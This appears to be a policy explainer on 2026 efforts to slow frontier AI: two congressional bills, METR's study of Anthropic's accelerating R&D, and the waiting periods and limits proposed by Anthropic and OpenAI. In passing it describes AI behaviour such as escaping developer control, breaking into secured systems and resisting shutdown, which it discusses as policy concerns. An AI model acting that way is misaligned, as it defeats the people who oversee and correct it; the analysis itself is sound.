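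Zuckerberg signed the accord, though he had not signed the September call for a slowdown. In it, the companies agreed to meet regularly on safety standards and acknowledged that laws may follow. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Both descriptions fit the accord because it doesn't set out next steps or a timetable.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

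Two bills in Congress would let the government stop AI development, in very different ways. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the narrower one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

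For this purpose, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or an escape from the developer's control.

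The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Within ten days the developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Without a renewal, the two orders could keep a model on hold for up to 135 days, compared with a total of 25 days for OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026.

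This power is for emergencies, and each order applies only to one developer and the models it names, so the Secretary could not use it to limit the pace of the whole industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out that the government would learn about far more than it could act on. Labs would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, which would presumably include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But to suspend the model, the Secretary would have to find an imminent risk of something much worse.

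The FRONTIER Act would also restrict the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, "including the President", to hold back a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the act had been in force in June, and the government had acted because of such a risk, Anthropic could have gone to court over the withdrawal of its two models.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

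Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Its pause would begin without requiring an official to find a danger. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations as the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold, so the pause would start near the limit proposed in the 2023 open letter.

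Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, say the pause would end when a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models, but they give no date. After the pause, companies would still need government permission to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

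The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so its definition matters. The sponsors' summary of 3 September covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the summary's definition, a model already on sale might have been illegal. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they instead described a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

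Even with this change, the bill may cover current models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, says the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. These are easier to test than general intelligence, but existing models have already done the first two. Whether the bill bans current systems or only future ones would depend on how many of the criteria a system must meet.

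Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company.

| | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
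|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| What starts a stop | An imminent catastrophic risk | The law itself |
| What stops | Some or all work on the models named in an order | Development of advanced AI |
| When it ends | After 45 days, or 90 days with renewals | When the new regulator has rules and a review process |
| Permanent ban | None | Superintelligence |
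| Heaviest penalties | $10 million a day, ten years in prison | Dissolution of the company, 20 years in prison |

Some lab employees support the stricter bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The employees who signed July's letter had asked only for the ability to slow down.

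Sanders' office justified the bill's ban partly by citing the labs' own promises to halt if their technology outran their safeguards. MeriTalk reports that the office complained that none of them had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". This was unfair to OpenAI, which had partly kept such a promise in August. But companies that say they may lose control of their products have little reason to object when a senator uses their statements to argue for a ban.

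### Public opinion and the veto

Americans are much less divided about the pace of AI than their politicians are. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours a slowdown, cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development, as do almost 80% of Republicans. These figures don't measure how much people would give up for a slower pace.

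The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is weaker evidence of support for a pause than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres. Landes points out that local campaigns against data centres were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. People who vote against a local data centre may have no opinion about training runs.

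From January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to the Republicans' 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Ordinary bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding Trump's veto would take two thirds of each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need this many Republicans:

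| | Senate Republicans needed | House Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| To pass a bill | 4 of 44 | None |
| To override a veto | 11 of 44 | 31 of 173 |

It is easy to imagine four Republican senators voting for the bill, since several have led efforts to regulate AI. Getting eleven would require a quarter of the party's senators to openly defy the president, and the Democrats might not all vote for a bill with 20-year prison terms. Wiblin thinks an override would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He suggests that in the meantime Congress could put some measures into bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill, and question lab staff under oath about the models they are training.

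The FRONTIER Act has better prospects than the Sanders–Casar bill because it began with sponsors from both parties. It was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill, partly to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. A stricter bill without its Republican sponsor would please more Democrats, but Democrats can't override a veto on their own.

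### The argument over compulsion

The best argument for a legal limit is that it also binds labs that would never volunteer. It can penalize racing enough to stop the less worried lab in the earlier payoff example, and a more worried lab can count on its rivals having to slow down too. It also removes the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with each other. Amodei had moved from asking for a waiver in September to proposing legislation by the end of November.

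The penalty has to be large enough to deter a lab from continuing. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day for each violation might cost it only about 7% of its daily sales. A lab that expected to win the market by continuing might accept that. Most of the deterrence would come from the threat of prison and of a court injunction.

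One objection is that the labs will shape the rules to suit themselves, and the FRONTIER Act gives some grounds for it. The act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as safety disclosure and outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. Labs that got a mild federal law would also escape stricter state laws. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which answers much of this objection. The largest developers would also choose and hire their own verifiers, though the government would license the verifiers and check their independence.

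Thresholds based on computing power go out of date. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, as in the earlier overhang example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a quarter of that in two years. The FRONTIER Act would then no longer cover a model with the same abilities. The official in charge could not correct this, because the bill lets the official raise the threshold but not lower it. The lower threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill would last longer, but it would also stop work on models no more capable than ones the public has used since 2023.

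Officials could also abuse the power to stop a lab. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary with a grudge against a company could suspend its best model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it to a judge. The company would get a hearing, but the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would conduct it. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, well within the limit for a provisional order. The bill limits the potential damage by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

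Officials might also leave the power unused. Trump appoints the Commerce Secretary, and a Secretary who shares his view that the danger is a hoax would never find it imminent. The Sanders–Casar pause avoids this problem by starting automatically, but the president would also control the department that decides when it ends, and could end it within weeks by having that department approve weak rules.

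## Did the pace fall? An outside measurement of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, no American law limited how fast a lab could improve its models, so Anthropic could set its own pace. Outsiders could see what it released and read what its leaders wrote, but they couldn't tell from either how fast the work was going inside. METR, the evaluation group, spent eleven weeks there trying to find out. On 5 November, nearly eight weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

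### Eleven weeks inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work done from 12 August to 29 October by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

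*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR had their scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them. With those dates, it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about the split. Amodei's case for pacing depends on labs using the extra time for safety. The check would have given outsiders a baseline for later comparisons.

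### What "twice as fast" means

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Suppose, with invented scores, that its best model had 100 points in October 2023, 115 a year later and 130 in October 2025, a gain of 15 points a year. If its best model then reaches 160 in October 2026, it has gained 30 points in one year. That is twice the earlier pace, though it doesn't make the model twice as capable. METR found a speedup close to this when it compared the past year with the two before it.

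METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the invented example, that would be a gain of 28.5 points, with a range of 22.5 to 42. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

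METR's overall judgement draws on evidence besides the index. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Even 1.3 times would be an acceleration.

Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.7 times when it released its small model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that the public had not seen. People who followed only the launches would therefore have underestimated the pace.

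### Where the extra speed came from

METR is confident that training compute does not explain the change. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, but no faster than before. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without that help. METR calls this judgement very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

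AI mostly helps people do research rather than replacing them. A researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now they try many more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, has a different explanation. In 2024 the labs began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score across all labs began growing 90% faster in April of that year. Nostalgebraist argues that this speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain later. The frontier is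 not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if coding agents had since doubled the pace again.

The timing fits, and METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Another reader, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also matched it quite well. METR's case that AI had become the main cause by October rests partly on evidence the public can't see, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

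Everyone in this dispute accepts that Anthropic sped up, but they disagree about what is likely to happen next. A new training method might raise the pace once and leave it there, whereas AI that speeds up research should keep raising the pace as the AI improves. METR found no clear sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

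### Easy grading and weak polls

The index covers tasks that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Labs can use reinforcement learning most easily where they can check the answer, so scores on such tasks may rise faster than a model's general usefulness. Models are also getting close to the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks. If the company's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, the later growth looks more dramatic than it should. METR also gives reasons its estimate may be too low, including evidence that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

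Staff gave a much larger number in informal Slack polls in October. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

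Even accurate answers would not measure the company's pace. Suppose a new model takes 100 days, of which staff spend 55 writing code and studying results and 45 waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster, their 55 days shrink to fewer than five, but the waiting still takes 45. The model now takes about 50 days, so the pace has doubled, which is about what METR found by other means.

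### The redactions and McCandlish's reply

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers where a cut affected its conclusions, but not what Anthropic had cut. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

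Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, replied the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

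McCandlish's second reason is a fair argument against publishing the details, though a company protecting its lead would withhold the same ones. It is a much weaker argument against showing the full report to officials in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the study and thinks Congress should subpoena the company for the rest.

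Anthropic's August risk report shows what outside access can add. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa writes, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

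The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold for automated research at two years of AI progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself. Passing it would not alone oblige Anthropic to stop, because its promises to delay also depend on its competitors.

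### What the study can show about September

METR's findings support Amodei's warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He dated the change to about the summer of 2026, while METR found that growth was faster from October 2025 and that AI's share increased over time.

But METR's study cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's essay. He published it on 12 September, about eleven months into the year of faster growth that METR measured. Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Only the last could plausibly reflect a decision made after the essay, and work on it had probably started before then. METR left 47 days after the essay came out. Its study therefore shows that Anthropic accelerated up to Amodei's call for restraint. It does not yet show that the company broke a promise, and Amodei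 had not promised a lower rate of progress anyway.

A slowdown would also have been very hard to detect so early. In the invented example, Anthropic gains 30 points a year, or 5 in two months. If it slowed by a third, it would gain 3.3 instead. That 1.7-point difference is about the size of the gaps in METR's data between public models and what dprkay takes to be unreleased versions of the same models. After a year the difference would be 10 points, which is much easier to see. But a lab that slowed to 20 points a year would still be improving a third faster than it did before October 2025, so anyone who promises to slow down should specify the starting speed.

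If METR repeated the study in 2027 with the same index, it could compare Anthropic's pace before and after the essay and see whether Anthropic's later delay in pretraining one model changed the trend. Anthropic would have to give METR access again and, ideally, restore the check on how it divides its computing power.

### Time horizons

METR's other measure covers the whole industry. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long people needed. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time for this horizon at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about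 an hour in March 2025.

Time horizons track the pace of research with a delay, because METR tested public models. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270. At half that speed, it would double every 7.2 months and reach about 86 hours. After only three months, the horizons would be about 48 and 36 hours, and one unusually good or bad model could hide the difference. A lab that kept its best models to itself would appear to slow down even if its research continued at full speed.

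The update also included tasks that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons are much shorter on real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He makes a good case about the current level of ability, but OpenAI's two success rates were only 23% and 13% in March, so its agents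 were still improving quickly at real work.

A slowdown could also show up in OpenAI's figures on how it uses its people and machines. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Pacing should produce this sort of shift. But the median researcher's use of agents also rose, by 62% from September to October, to $2,400 a day at list prices. Some of that rise may be a rebound, because OpenAI had stopped running its frontier models internally for the last part of September.

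### Releases since the essay

The labs kept bringing out major models after 12 September:

| When in 2026 | Lab | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 12 October | Meta | Muse Wonder |
| November | OpenAI | Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 |
| November | Google | Gemini Neon |
| November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Mowshowitz was so far behind by Thanksgiving that he had yet to review what OpenAI's new models could do (*AI #196*). The table shows the pace of release, which can differ a lot from the pace of research. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before Amodei published his essay, so its launch about two weeks later is not evidence of whether he meant what he wrote. OpenAI's cancelled October release of Astra 6.1 had little lasting effect on the sequence, since customers had version 6.2 by late November.

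A real slowdown would lengthen the gaps between models that clearly beat the previous best, though cheap or slightly improved models could keep coming out at the old rate. To tell whether a lab had slowed its research or was holding back finished work, outsiders would also need to know when staff started using each model, information METR had at Anthropic.

### Capital spending

Plans for chips and data centres are evidence of intent. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion Tom's Hardware gives for the same four companies in 2025. Amazon and Microsoft supply computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI.

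These plans show that the companies expect to need far more computing power, but not what they will use it for. They use the same data centres to train new models and to answer customers' questions, so spending could stay high even if training slowed. Spending could also fall because investors lost patience. Companies order chips and buildings long in advance, so much of the 2026 budget predates the September essay.

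A slowdown would more likely show up in the 2027 and 2028 budgets, as smaller orders for training clusters or a larger share of chips going to safety research and existing customers.

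## Anthropic's delay and its proposed waiting periods

METR left Anthropic too early to see whether the company slowed down after September. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. He asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait much longer.

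### Five principles for a law

Amodei names five things that a federal law on frontier AI should contain:

- Labs must assess the risks of the models they sell.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test those models.
- Evaluators with employee-like access must work inside the labs.
- A lab must wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successors.
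- The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match.

The waiting period is the most original of these. It would give people time to study a model before the model helps to make another. Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running away, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the wait would apply even if no official had found imminent danger. Anthropic had already told investors why it might need such a wait. In its October share-sale filing, it conceded that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that one model could pass on flaws to the next that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists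 93 pages of risks*.

A qualified agency could extend the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials in charge of it. The objection has some force here, because an agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could turn it into a pause.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the federal rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that the risk assessments would restrain a lab that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually uses.

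Anthropic had recently been promoting a weaker proposal to Congress, a draft bill that Politico reported on in October. According to the software blog Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead said two days later that the company would revise the language on state law. Amodei's essay may reflect a real change of mind since then, but it gives Congress only an outline, without bill text.

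Amodei still rejects a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on who joins the pause, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, his case against pausing depends on the other two reasons.

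### What Anthropic put off

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. It has used the time to move people to security and monitoring, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

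Amodei says the pretraining delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible suspicion of one. OpenAI's training pauses earlier in the year differed on this point, and they are not known to have covered pretraining. Anthropic's delay is the closest any lab is known to have come to pacing.

The delay could hurt Anthropic's competitive position and its revenue. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $7.7 billion for six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week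 delay would cost about $770 million. Anthropic can afford that, since it has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

Losing some of its lead would not end Anthropic's influence either. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in front can still draw others toward safer practices, though less powerfully. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Both concessions weaken Anthropic's February argument that a careful company would lose its influence if it stopped alone.

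The 14-day hold begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the hold, staff may use the model for alignment, security and other safety work, but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. The hold is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait he wants Congress to impose, probably because a lab that waits alone gives rivals an advantage that a common rule would not.

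Google does not appear to be waiting. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

### What the waits are worth

METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 109.5 days, can be used to roughly estimate the effect of these delays. If all progress stopped for *d* days, a lab's time horizon would be shorter than it otherwise would have been by a factor of 2^(*d*/109.5). For the six-week pretraining delay, the factor is about 1.3, so a lab that would have reached a horizon of 27 hours would instead be at about 21. A single delay does not lower the rate of progress afterwards, so the lab would stay six weeks behind its old schedule.

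A hold on every new model could lower the rate of progress because the delay recurs. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If, on that basis, a new model arrives every six weeks and all progress stops during each hold, a 14-day hold stretches the cycle from 42 days to 56, and the lab works at 42/56, or 75%, of its former rate. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a future lab that can produce a new model every week.

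| Hold on each new model | Factor in time horizon | Rate left if a model takes six weeks | Rate left if a model takes one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 | 75% | 33% |
| 60 days | 1.46 | 41% | 10% |
| 90 days | 1.77 | 32% | 7% |

For a lab like Anthropic today, these are upper bounds on the slowdown, because work does not stop during a hold. Staff still have the previous model, training runs already under way continue, and people can plan experiments and prepare data. Safety work is exempt, and some of its results, such as better training environments, may also make models more capable. A model that doesn't advance the frontier doesn't trigger a hold.

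The simple calculation exaggerates the loss of speed. METR's figures imply that without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice. If staff lost all AI help, including that of older models, for the first 14 days of every 42, their average pace would be (14 × 1.2 + 28 × 2)/42, or about 1.73, which is 87% of full speed rather than 75%. With a 60-day hold, the next model would arrive before the hold on the last one ended. Even if staff then never had AI help, they would work at 1.2 times the old pace, or 60% of full speed, rather than the 41% in the table. But they would always have models more than 60 days old, so the loss would be smaller still.

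A waiting period would have more effect if AI took over most of the research, because progress would then depend much more on how soon each model could start work on the next. Tech Trenches reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

When each model helps to build its successor, a 60-day wait limits a lab to about six generations a year, however quickly it can train them. A 90-day wait limits it to four. Anthropic now produces a model every six weeks, or nearly nine a year, so either wait would keep a runaway loop below today's rate. Anthropic's own 14-day hold would allow 26 a year, three times the current rate. The hold is therefore a useful trial of the procedure, but it would do little to limit the danger Amodei describes.

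Even the longer waits limit only how often one generation of models can build the next. If each new model were a much bigger improvement than the last, a lab could obey a 90-day wait and still progress very quickly. The capability thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle would have to address that case.

### Is self-improvement a reason to slow down yet?

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress split the case for slowing automated research into three claims: labs are close to full automation, full automation would be very risky, and being able to slow it down is a good response. They find the first claim plausible but unproven. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. But a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns to research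 could keep overall progress at its present rate even as AI does more of the work.

They worry about a much faster world, where jumps as large as Mythos come every week or even every day. Defenders can patch software before attackers get a new model, but they have no comparable way to protect people from an engineered virus. A lab's internal models could also get so far ahead of public ones that the lab gains dangerous economic or political power.

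Fist and Khan conclude that governments should prepare now and slow research only if serious risks appear, because AI could bring great benefits and slowing it would be "a drastic step". They also warn that an unprepared government might do something worse in a panic, such as banning data centres.

Amodei's hold already shifts some effort away from risky research, as Fist and Khan propose, because it still allows the new model to be used for safety work. But he would apply it to every new frontier model without first showing that the model's help with research was dangerous. Evidence since Fist and Khan wrote has strengthened his case. They used a January estimate that time horizons double every seven months, and METR's newer figure is nearly twice as fast, though still far from weekly jumps. On their reasoning, the burden of a 14-day hold is small enough to adopt it now, while a compulsory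 90-day wait is harder to justify before AI does much more of the research. Congress could accommodate both views by writing the longer wait into law now and having it take effect when the automation of AI research reaches a stated level.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published an essay of its own on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would relax them as confidence in alignment grew. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

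OpenAI's limit restricts how capable a system may be, whereas Amodei's waiting period restricts how soon a system can help build another. A lab could approach OpenAI's limit at full speed, and under Amodei's waiting period it could pass any level of ability given enough time. The two companies agree more closely on thresholds, since OpenAI also wants labs to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, and the first would mainly test whether people can still monitor the models.

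Altman had said earlier in November that it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years of AI like the last four, Business Today reports. But the essay gives no numerical thresholds, no timetable and no body to enforce the limits, as Tech Trenches points out. OpenAI does say it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Like Anthropic's promise to stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, this commitment depends on a judgement the company would make about itself.

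### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei promised in September to provide evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same. The evaluators would have tools and permissions similar to those of staff who do comparable risk assessments, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Its AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which Anthropic pays for directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the labs they assess. An evaluator who finds a serious fault should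 not have to worry about how it will affect a colleague's contract.

METR's access is a better example of what Amodei promised. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. McCandlish explained in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced that this arrangement is separate from METR's study of the company's speed, which began earlier.

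Anthropic is building three tiers of access for its evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

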